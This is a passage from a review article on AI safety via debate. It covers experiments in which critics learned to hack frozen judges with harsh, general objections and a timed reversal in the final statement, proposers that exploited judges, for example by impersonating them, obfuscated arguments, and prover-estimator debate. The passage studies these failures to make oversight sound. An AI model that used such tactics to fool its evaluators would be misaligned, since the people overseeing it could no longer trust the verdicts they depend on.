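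In one experiment, researchers trained debaters on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters played both roles, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the frozen judge. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

- the single-player baseline
- a reward for matching the correct answer
- a short debate, with a solution and a critique
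- a long debate, with a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a final statement from the critic

Accuracy on new problems rose in all four setups. As the researchers had expected, both debates beat the baseline but fell short of training on correct answers. When they used the Qwen model as the judge too, the four results were about the same, because that judge could classify nearly every solution correctly from the start.

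However, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the long debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. The Qwen judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, general terms. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete or short of a full proof, whether or not they contained an error. In the long debates, it also learned to agree with the solution in its first critique, leaving the proposer nothing to rebut, and then to call the solution wrong in its final statement.

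The proposer kept improving because the judge still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. The difference in their average rewards is 1 − m − f, where m is the share of right answers the judge rejects and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the critic gets the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, the difference is still 0.15. It is zero only when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, which is roughly what happened when Kenton and colleagues let their critic write as much as it liked.

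Critique length may also explain why this judge got worse while theirs stayed stable. They limited critiques to 150 words, while each turn in the MATH experiment could run to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words.

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for debate. The researchers used a single random seed and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why the researchers limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within that limit.

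### The advantage of speaking last

The researchers blamed the critic's behaviour on two features of the game. The critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and it always had the last word.

Nobody can answer the last statement in a debate. If the critic invents an error there, the proposer has no chance to quote the line that refutes it, and the judge has to check the accusation alone. Let J(a, c) be the judge's score for the proposer after solution a and critique c. If the critic may add a final statement d, the score under its best play becomes

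min over d of J(a, c, d).

This can't be higher than J(a, c) if the critic can choose to add nothing, so an extra final turn never hurts a critic that plays well. How much it helps depends on how readily the judge believes claims it cannot check.

Kenton and colleagues' longer debates ended with the proposer's rebuttal, and their weakened judge was harder to hack with the rebuttal than without it. The long debates on MATH ended with the critic. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but a developer should not assume that extra turns will help no matter who takes the last one.

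Some judges also favour a debater because of when it speaks. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side spoke last. People showed the opposite bias in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They picked the true side 63% of the time when it spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. An experimenter can cancel this bias by swapping the speaking order if the debaters have equal roles. Swapping is harder when one debater has to present a solution before the other can criticize it.

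The researchers suggest having both debaters write their final statements at the same time, and penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Someone would have to decide whether the proposer had shown this, and a judge that believes empty accusations might get that decision wrong too. The researchers tested neither change and were unsure whether such repairs would make the game robust or only expose subtler failures.

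### Selecting arguments from a tree

Arcadia Alignment studied optimization without training the debaters. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than 50,000 texts: 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each debate and gave a one-word verdict on whether the solution was right. The proposer's score was the probability that Qwen assigned to "yes".

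Selection works backwards through this tree. For each critique, the procedure favours the rebuttals that raise the proposer's score most. For each solution, it favours the critiques that lower the score most after the rebuttals. It then picks the solution with the highest remaining score. Each step is a best-of-n selection, so the group could strengthen the proposer and the critic independently. Most results use the best of 10, a KL divergence of about 1.4 nats by the best-of-n formula.

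An invented example shows what the critic can contribute. Suppose the judge gives two solutions these scores:

| Solution | No critique | After three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The wrong solution wins without a critic, but an average critique is enough to put the right one ahead. Choosing the most damaging critique only widens its lead.

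The real results followed this pattern. The group used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, made up of programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised that score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the drop in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selecting by the judge's score alone improved accuracy by 20 percentage points, and adding a rebuttal again helped.

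On the Lean proofs, a critique reduced the hacking, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the judge accept more proofs. Letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate on these proofs, but on the other two tasks, debate beat extra thinking of the same length.

Optimizing the critic did not measurably change accuracy on any of the three tasks. In a follow-up analysis, one of the researchers compared two ways of using extra critiques and rebuttals. Averaging the judge's scores over many of them helped a lot. Searching for the most damaging ones added almost nothing, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Most of the protection in this experiment therefore came from averaging rather than from a strong opponent.

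The average hides differences between questions. An optimized critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, mainly by finding an input on which the program failed. One of these problems asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed the formula

N × M × (N × M + N − 1)

from a single example. With two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and found no error, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. The strongest critique calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the proposer's score fell to zero.

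Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. The first step always reaches one of the two ends. After that, each two-step trip through the centre has an even chance of reaching the other end, so the walk needs two trips on average and takes 1 + 4 = 5 steps. The formula does fail on this input, so the judge's verdict was right, but it was based on a wrong number. Selecting for damaging critiques can favour a miscalculation as easily as a real counterexample, which may be one reason a stronger critic did not help more on average.

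On another problem, an optimized critic made the result worse. The wrong program used a search method that can fail when costs rise and fall in steps. The critic pointed this out, but on every input the critic worked through, the program gave the right answer. This is closer to a hidden flaw than most exploits in other experiments, because the critic had a plausible objection and could not demonstrate it. But its prompt forbade it to concede, so naming a weakness doesn't show that it had detected the error. It also had no private reasoning to search for a failing input.

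### Fixed and trained critics

The tree experiment conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a critic helps only if it trains alongside the proposer.

The amount of optimization could account for the difference. If neither the judge nor the critic changes, the proposer faces a fixed scoring rule:

S(a) = the average of J(a, c) over the critiques c that the critic tends to write.

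This rule may be much more accurate than the judge alone, but it still makes errors, and long training can lead a model to exploit them. Picking the best of 10 or 20 ordinary solutions applies far less optimization pressure. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggest that a trained critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the untrained one.

Selection within each question also cannot reveal a trick that works on every question unless the untrained model already uses it occasionally. The policy in Kenton and colleagues' baseline gradually learned such a trick, impersonating the judge in almost every answer.

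The judges also differed. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight reasoned verdicts, while the judge in the tree experiment normally answered with a single word. This difference is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because letting that judge reason on the programming problems improved the single-player results but changed little else.

A direct test would be to train two proposers for the same number of steps, with the same judge and word limit, one against a fixed critic and the other against a critic that learns. If the fixed critic helped at first and then stopped helping, both findings would be right.

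### When a second opinion helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critique helps a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones without any training or other optimization. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The critic was a copy of the proposer and could agree with the solution instead of attacking it. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer defended its own answer.

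Their main measure rewards a judge for being accurate on both right and wrong answers. A commenter objected that it also favours judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced, so debate might look better than it was. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an article about the experiments that the researchers updated in June 2026, answers the objection with other measures. One of them, Youden's J, equals 1 − m − f, which is also the extra reward that a right answer earns in training. The table gives the change in this quantity when a critic joins, worked out from the article's figures for balanced accuracy. It also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking:

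| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in 1 − m − f | Judge checked, no critic (%) | Judge checked, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.28 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.26 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +0.29 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +0.02 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.01 | 67 | 53 |

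The critic made a large difference for three pairs and almost none for the other two. For the first three, the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critique to help. The critic must be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarizing it. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the other two. Five pairs are too few to show whether one condition would be enough, and the successful judges were also more capable in general.

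Two of their examples illustrate the second condition. In one, the program had to build a tree with n points for which a certain sum equals a given number s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge accepted the program until the critic suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum must be at least 5. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

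In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was zero and explained how to expose the flaw. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, though the code had no such case. It then rejected the objection, and the wrong answer won.

On programming problems, judges who heard two independent advocates for the solution still did worse than judges who heard a debate, so the second opinion had to be able to disagree. The judge reached the same verdict with or without further rounds of argument in 94–99% of cases.

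The June update makes it less clear that the judges were checking for themselves. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) fell from 88% to 47% when the critic was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers concluded that much of the benefit probably came from judges accepting a better-informed critic's verdicts without checking them.

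Accepting the critic's verdict without checking it works as long as the critic is trying to be accurate. The critic in these experiments was not rewarded for winning and could agree with a good solution. If training rewards the critic for every rejection, a trusting judge will also accept its false accusations. This is how the Llama judge in the MATH experiment came to reject so many right answers.

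### Image debates with weaker optimization

Another 2026 experiment varied the strength of the players directly. It improved on the digit-recognition game from Irving and colleagues' original proposal, which had compared debate with random evidence but not with a single player. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four of the 36 cells in an image. In the single-player version, the proposer named what the image showed and then chose all four cells to reveal. In a debate, the critic chose two of them, aiming to lower the judge's score for the proposer's answer.

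The researchers controlled the players' strength with quantilization. A quantilizer ranks its options by expected score and picks at random from the best k. With k = 1 it always takes the best option, and with the largest k it picks at random from all the options. They applied this only to the choice of cells. The proposer always named the answer with the highest expected score.

A proposer that reveals random cells does best by naming the answer that the judge scores highest on average over all 58,905 possible views. No single view matters much, so the judge's mistakes on unusual views mostly cancel out. On handwritten digits, the judge was right 60.6% of the time from one random view, but the answer with the highest average score was right 93.5% of the time.

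The table shows how often the proposer named the right answer against a frozen judge. The researchers used three image collections, each in its original form and in an altered form without the simplest statistical differences between classes. All figures are percentages:

| Images | Network that sees the whole image | Judge averaged over all views | Single player, full strength | Debate, full strength |
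|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, altered | 99.7 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 90.5 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, altered | 97.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Photographs | 70.9 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Photographs, altered | 69.6 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

As the single player grew stronger, it found rare views that made the judge confident in a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. With debate, accuracy stayed close to the average over all views. Even at its best setting, debate beat that average by at most 2.9 points and remained far below the network that saw the whole image.

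The critic therefore seems to have helped mainly by restraining the proposer. With control of two cells, it could keep the proposer away from the most misleading views, but it did not help the judge recognize much that a simple average would miss. If this were the only benefit of debate, a developer could get most of it more easily by optimizing less.

Averaging works unusually well on images because a few random pieces of a picture give some evidence of what it shows, whereas a few random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about its plot. The players could also only reveal cells. They could not explain why a cell mattered or break a claim into smaller ones, which is where debate's theoretical advantage is supposed to come from. The experiment shows that a critic can protect a frozen judge without that advantage, but not how much the advantage would add in a debate with words.

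### Retraining the judge

The same researchers also trained judges on the views that the players chose, updating them after every batch. The judge saw the proposer's answer and learned to name the true answer. Debate's advantage then disappeared. On the digits, the single player named the right answer 94.4% of the time and the best version of debate 94.1%. On the altered clothing images, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. Debates in which the players alternated one cell at a time did clearly worse than both, and the researchers could not explain why.

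These judges learned to trust the proposer most of the time and to penalize it when the visible cells revealed a lie. That was enough to discourage most lies, with or without a critic. The result supports the view that the critic had mainly compensated for errors a better-trained judge would not make.

The outcome also depends on what the judge learns to predict. In another version, the judge learned only to predict whether the proposer's answer was correct. For ten of the 13 judges, the proposer ended up no more accurate than chance, even though the judge's training error fell steadily. A developer who watched only that error would have thought that training was going well. If the proposer is nearly always wrong, a judge can do well at this task by rejecting everything, and training then gives the proposer no incentive to become right.

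Every update in the image experiment used the true answer. In real use, developers would rarely have that answer and would rely on people's verdicts instead. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a GPT-4 judge on 1,611 transcripts that people had judged, and estimates that roughly a tenth of those verdicts might be wrong. Such a judge could learn people's errors, including any tendency to accept a long argument in which nobody has found a flaw.

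Training a judge and debaters together in language is also difficult. Anthropic set out to do this in 2023 with questions about long passages. Guan and Hou (2026) tried a related game on similar questions in *When Debate Fails*. One model splits a claim into subclaims, and another estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. They retrained the estimator at every step, using a stronger model's answers as ground truth. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear trend, and the other model hardly changed.

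Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what can be learned through training, and argue that small scale is not the only cause. But their main models had only one billion parameters and often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Models with up to eight billion parameters, which is still small, did not learn reliably either. Since the model making the claims barely changed, the retrained estimator never faced a strong attempt to exploit it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether retraining would protect a judge from capable debaters.

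### Debate judges and static reward models

An exploit that works on a static reward model keeps earning reward throughout training. Adding a fixed critic makes the score more accurate but does not solve this problem. A critic that learns can find an objection that the judge accepts, and the exploit then stops earning reward. Overoptimization curves measured on static reward models therefore do not apply directly to debate, even when the judge is frozen.

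However, a frozen judge still makes errors, and the critic can exploit them too. In the MATH experiment, the judge mainly erred by rejecting right answers, whereas judges without a critic mostly came to accept wrong ones. The proposer can still learn from such a judge, but the judge's verdicts become less useful for anything else, such as deciding whether to trust a particular answer. A developer can detect this shift only by measuring the two kinds of error separately on questions with known answers.

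Most of the evidence that a trained opponent adds more than a second opinion comes from Kenton and colleagues, the only one of these groups to report that debate kept a frozen judge stable through long training. In the tree experiment, where the pressure was lower, ordinary critiques provided nearly all the protection. Both kinds of critic protect the judge only if they lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. Against an obfuscated argument, a critic could raise only the same general doubt it could raise against a long, correct argument, so training it to express that doubt more forcefully would lower the scores of both.

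## Judges that can ask for subclaims

Most of the judges described so far gave a verdict on a whole text. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters break a claim into subclaims and the judge decides only the last one in dispute. Splitting up the text is not enough, because the policy in Kenton and colleagues' single-player training hacked the judge despite the numbered steps, possibly because nobody directed the judge to the doubtful ones. A debate is supposed to direct the judge to the doubtful steps, and its rules have to stop a dishonest debater from leading the judge away from the flaw.

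### An invented debate under three rules

Suppose a town has rerouted its hospital bus, and the question is whether patients now get to the hospital faster. They don't. The ride is ten minutes shorter, but the walk to the new stop takes fifteen minutes longer. The proposer argues that they do, in two steps:

1. The average journey is now shorter.
2. If the average journey is shorter, patients get there faster.

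In an open exchange, the critic might ask whether "journey" includes the walk. The proposer could reply that passengers like the new buses, and the judge might not notice that this doesn't answer the question. Structured rounds prevent this kind of evasion. The critic objects to one step, the next round is only about that objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

The proposer can still exploit the ambiguity of "journey". If the critic attacks the first step, the proposer says "journey" meant the bus ride, which is shorter. If the critic attacks the second, the proposer says it meant the whole trip from home. Each defence works on its own, but no single meaning makes both steps true.

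Cross-examination removes this freedom. The software saves a copy of the proposer from when it wrote the two steps, and the critic can later ask the copy whether "journey" includes the walk. The copy is not told which step the critic is attacking, so it cannot choose the meaning that protects that step. If it answers yes, the critic attacks the first step, and if it answers no, the critic attacks the second. If it picks between the two answers at random with equal probability, the critic can ask ten times and has about a 99.8% chance of getting conflicting answers to show the judge.

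The proposer could also bluff. It might claim that the critic's figure for the walk is wrong, and ask to examine the survey behind it, then the map, then the definition of a patient. If these requests carried no penalty, it could keep making them until the debate ended in a draw. Recursion payments deduct a little from a debater's score each time it chooses what to examine next. If a win is worth 1 and each choice deducts 0.05, a critic who reaches a real flaw in four choices still gains 0.8, while a bluffer who makes four choices finds nothing, loses the debate and has 0.2 deducted as well.

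Barnes explained to Filan (2021) that the payments let the judge benefit from what the debaters know. A judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to pursue, but the debaters know which mistake is real.

### The human physics debates

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed the first two of these rules at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. People played the part of the models. Two debaters who understood a physics problem defended different answers, one of which was wrong, before a judge who knew much less physics. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes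 of reading.

In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers from an online marketplace judged the transcripts, often too hastily. The debates were unreliable even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on each one and could question the debaters. The researchers then began looking for dishonest strategies that won and changing the rules to stop them.

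Evasion was one of the first problems. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side pretended not to understand, then asked a question of its own. Structured rounds made evasion harder but ambiguity worse, because a debater had only 250 characters for an argument of two to four claims. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice if the opponent challenged the increase in displacement, and the ice and the air together if the opponent challenged the spill.

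Cross-examination seemed to solve this. The researchers could not save a copy of a person, so whenever an answer surprised the opponent, they had the debaters replay the debate from the ambiguous statement.

Barnes and Christiano report further fixes, including the recursion payments. Debaters could make several true claims that were misleading in combination, so Barnes and Christiano let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the answer. They also had to stop debaters from winning by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest side puts it at 99.99%. If the side whose probability was closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest side wins 98% of the time. Scoring each side by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome removes this advantage. The honest side then averages −0.10 and the dishonest side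 −0.18, because the dishonest side scores very badly in the 2% of cases where the claim is false.

One remaining problem was that an argument counted as correct under the rules if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. An early example was a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. Barnes was confident that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued that one jet reaches further, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

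By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published three, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, each as a tree of subclaims. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by reading every subclaim.

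The rules that defeated the earlier tricks don't help against obfuscated arguments. Almost any subclaim the judge asks about will be sound. A saved copy of the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently, because the argument does not rely on ambiguity. The payments may even penalize the honest side, since a critic who has to guess where the flaw is pays for every guess and rarely finds it.

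Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a counting problem much like the game about primes described earlier. Suppose both debaters know the exact total for a very large range, but can only estimate the counts for smaller ranges until these become short enough to count exactly. The proposer overstates the total by eight. It estimates the count for each half, then raises both estimates equally until they add up to the false total. The critic has no reason to suspect one half more than the other. Each guess leaves behind about half of the excess, so after ten rounds the expected excess is

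8 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.008.

If the estimates are good, the proposer's count for the last range is almost certainly correct.

Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might let judges recognize obfuscated arguments on sight, but neither reliably distinguished them from honest ones. Like obfuscated arguments, the honest arguments they wrote out were long, and one wrong step could ruin them. Two of these had about 30 subclaims each when less than half complete. An honest debater who relied on intuition may also have to construct a separate argument that the judge can follow, so its argument, like an obfuscated one, may not reflect how it actually reached its belief.

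These debates are direct evidence that people trying to win can discover obfuscated arguments. Researchers had predicted the problem from theory several years earlier, and the debates showed that it could arise in ordinary language. In the free-text debates, obfuscation was less clearly helpful because the dishonest side had easier tactics. Obfuscation became the main obstacle once the rules removed those tactics, much as a new exploit replaced a blocked one in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

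The evidence has limits. The debaters were a small group of people rather than models that learned from reward, and some of them had helped write the rules and understood why a hidden error would win. The researchers also did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes later suggested that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better with arguments that rested on several independent lines of evidence.

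### The cost of more judging

Every additional subclaim gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the judge accepts a false subclaim with probability f, and the proposer can choose among n false subclaims, any of which would win the debate. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of these subclaims would succeed is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 2%, this probability is 18% for ten subclaims and 64% for 50. Training against a frozen judge can teach the proposer which false subclaims the judge accepts. A critic can likewise look for true subclaims that the judge would reject.

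A judge who misunderstands a subclaim once will probably misunderstand it again, and other judges may share the misunderstanding, so repeated judging probably helps less than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, the majority of three verdicts would be wrong only about 0.12% of the time, and the chance of an available error among 50 subclaims would fall from 64% to 6%, with three times as many judgments.

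Errors also cluster around particular kinds of subclaim. Suppose a judge accepts every false subclaim that cites an official report but no other false ones. If 2% of the false subclaims in a test set cite such a report, the measured error rate is 2%. But the proposer writes the subclaims, so it can learn to cite a report every time and get every false subclaim accepted. On a subject where nobody could cite a report, it would have no error to exploit.

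In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Irving replied that such a systematic bias could spoil the result even if people judged every branch of the argument.

Small doubts can also defeat long honest arguments. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the widest gap between the two sides' probabilities for any final subclaim was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable. Even that confidence may not be enough for the whole argument. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 necessary steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is only about 55%.

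A judge who could check every step would not need a critic to locate the flaw. But Barnes and Christiano point out that the debaters could then write out their whole arguments for a trained model to check. In theory, cross-examination lets a judge settle problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

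*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a compromise in which the proposer writes out every step, the critic points to one, and the judge checks only that one. The critic can find the flaw by going through the steps, because each is simple enough to check. But the argument may be too long to write out. If a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, and each takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. Explaining only one of the model's steps would take only 1,000, but the critic would have to know which one to choose.

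The essay also suggests letting the critic test whether the proposer can solve subproblems of the kind its argument relies on. The critic would create a similar problem whose solution it already knew. In the RSA example, it could multiply two large primes and ask which ranges contain the factors of the product. If the proposer could not answer, the judge would have little reason to trust its claims about the factors of RSA-2048. The idea works only for some kinds of problem.

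### Probabilities in place of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which nobody has to locate the flaw to defeat an obfuscated argument. In prover-estimator debate, the critic becomes an estimator, who says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the proposer has to show that these probabilities are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. The proposer says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
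2. The proposer says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program picks one combination at random, using these probabilities, and works out whether the claim would then be true. The result determines the reward for the round.
5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for that subclaim.
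6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict determines the reward.

In each round, the proposer receives

w · s · (v − p)

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The value of s is 1 if the proposer said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The weight w grows from round to round, so that exposing the estimator late in the debate outweighs the proposer's earlier losses. The proposer also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

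Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The main claim then has a probability of zero, while each subclaim has a probability of 90%. The proposer picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge then decides that subclaim, the proposer gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Leaving out the weight, its average reward is

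0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If all ten subclaims were true and the estimator gave the same probabilities, the proposer would gain 0.1 every time. The estimator can therefore beat an obfuscated argument just by giving calibrated probabilities. A single debate may look the same in both cases, because the difference appears only in the average over many debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. Whatever strategy the proposer uses, some estimator with comparable computing power can prevent the proposer from earning a significant average reward for false answers. An honest proposer earns at least a certain positive reward against any estimator, provided it can answer its own subclaims correctly and its argument is stable.

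Stability means that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where the stability parameter ρ is higher for more fragile arguments.

The introduction's two arguments about published papers show the difference. With a two-thirds majority, random errors in a quarter of the supporting papers are enough to change the conclusion, so each supporting paper has a 25% chance of being wrong and ρ is 4. With a majority of 50 to 49, one error is enough, so each supporting paper has a 2% chance of being the wrong one and ρ is 50.

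The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For three rounds, that is 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 125,000 when ρ is 50. Long mathematical proofs are a poor fit because each step is necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical parts of an argument, with debate used for the less exact claims.

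An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects it by defining stability in terms of each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong, instead of its chance of being wrong given the answers to other subclaims.

The result weakens one step of the inference from hacked judges. Whether an obfuscated argument wins depends on the debate's rules as well as the judge, and under these rules it need not win. But a fragile honest argument can also lose, even if both debaters know its conclusion is true. In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes says the protocol does not solve the original physics examples, because the problem was always to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated would also keep false arguments from winning, but it would reject some honest ones too.

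The protocol's practical value therefore depends on how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a claim has a stable argument whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support it. Someone still has to establish that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could do this accurately.

The proof of the guarantee against false answers shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training would find it. The proof constructs the estimator through a series of corrections, each of which requires the true answers to the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure in practice. Their upper bound on the estimator's size also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so they assume that each round has only a few.

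Another assumption is that the estimator knows whatever the proposer knows. Irving expects that a much stronger proposer could make arguments the estimator cannot defend against. *How to Avoid Debate*, a theoretical paper from 2026, objects that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally capable models, one of them truthful. It studies proofs in which a single model has to convince the judge.

### An attempt to train the estimator

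The game that Guan and Hou tried to train small models to play (see the previous section) was a version of prover-estimator debate. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a question about a long passage was correct. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

In each of up to 100 training iterations, the researchers updated the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's answers. They updated the proposer with GRPO only every fifth iteration, which gave the estimator time to adapt to the proposer's current strategy, as recommended in the theory.

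Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models converged to "degenerate strategies" that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. But the proposer's reward stayed mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model remained almost flat, which suggests that it learned very little. Guan and Hou say that a frozen proposer would probably have behaved much the same.

In the one debate they publish, from a run with three-billion-parameter models, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

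These models did not meet the theory's requirement that an honest proposer be able to split a claim sensibly and answer the resulting subclaims. When a proposer can't do this, a failed training run does not show whether the incentives would work for more capable models. Guan and Hou could not easily test more capable models, because 120 iterations with their largest models took four days.

The experiment provides even less evidence about obfuscated arguments. To save computing power, Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow, which ruled out many of the long arguments where obfuscation arises. They did not include arguments with planted flaws or measure whether either model could find a flaw. They recommend testing the protocol on deep arguments with hidden flaws only after the verdicts on the final subclaims are reliable, the proposer's subclaims are coherent and the estimator's probabilities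 are accurate.

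## What the cases share, and why a judge exploit is not an obfuscated argument

None of the experiments described so far trained debaters on long arguments with hidden flaws. The case for expecting obfuscated arguments therefore rests mostly on experiments where policies fooled judges in other ways, and its strength depends on how closely those exploits resemble obfuscation. The table compares one main experiment from each of the eight bodies of evidence, using the four questions from the introduction.

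| Evidence | Optimization | Judge | Opponent | Could a similar critic have located the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models (Gao and colleagues) | Best of up to 60,000 samples, or reinforcement learning | Frozen | None | Yes in the published riddle, otherwise untested |
| Text and Go (the KataGo adversary) | Training to beat one program | Fixed rules of Go | KataGo, frozen | KataGo noticed too late, but an amateur could see it |
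| Language-model graders (Liu and colleagues) | Up to 1,200 steps | Frozen | None | Yes, by quoting the invented rule |
| Predicted flaws (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*) | 300 steps | Frozen | None | Yes, the answers contained no mathematics |
| Human evaluators (Wen and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning on stand-ins for human ratings | Frozen in training, people afterwards | None | Probably, with a failing input or a search of the passage |
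| Google DeepMind's debates (Kenton and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning with and without a critic | Frozen | In the debates only | Yes in the published examples |
| Smaller debate experiments (MATH problems) | Reinforcement learning for both roles | Frozen | Yes | The critic did the exploiting, with objections that named no error |
| Subclaims (Barnes and Christiano) | People looking for ways to win | Human | Yes | No, as far as the debaters could tell |

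The last column relies mainly on published examples, because hardly any studies had a critic look for the errors in the false outputs. Among model-written arguments, the closest case to a hidden flaw came from the tree experiment, where a critic named a weakness in a program but could not find an input that made it fail.

### Errors within reach

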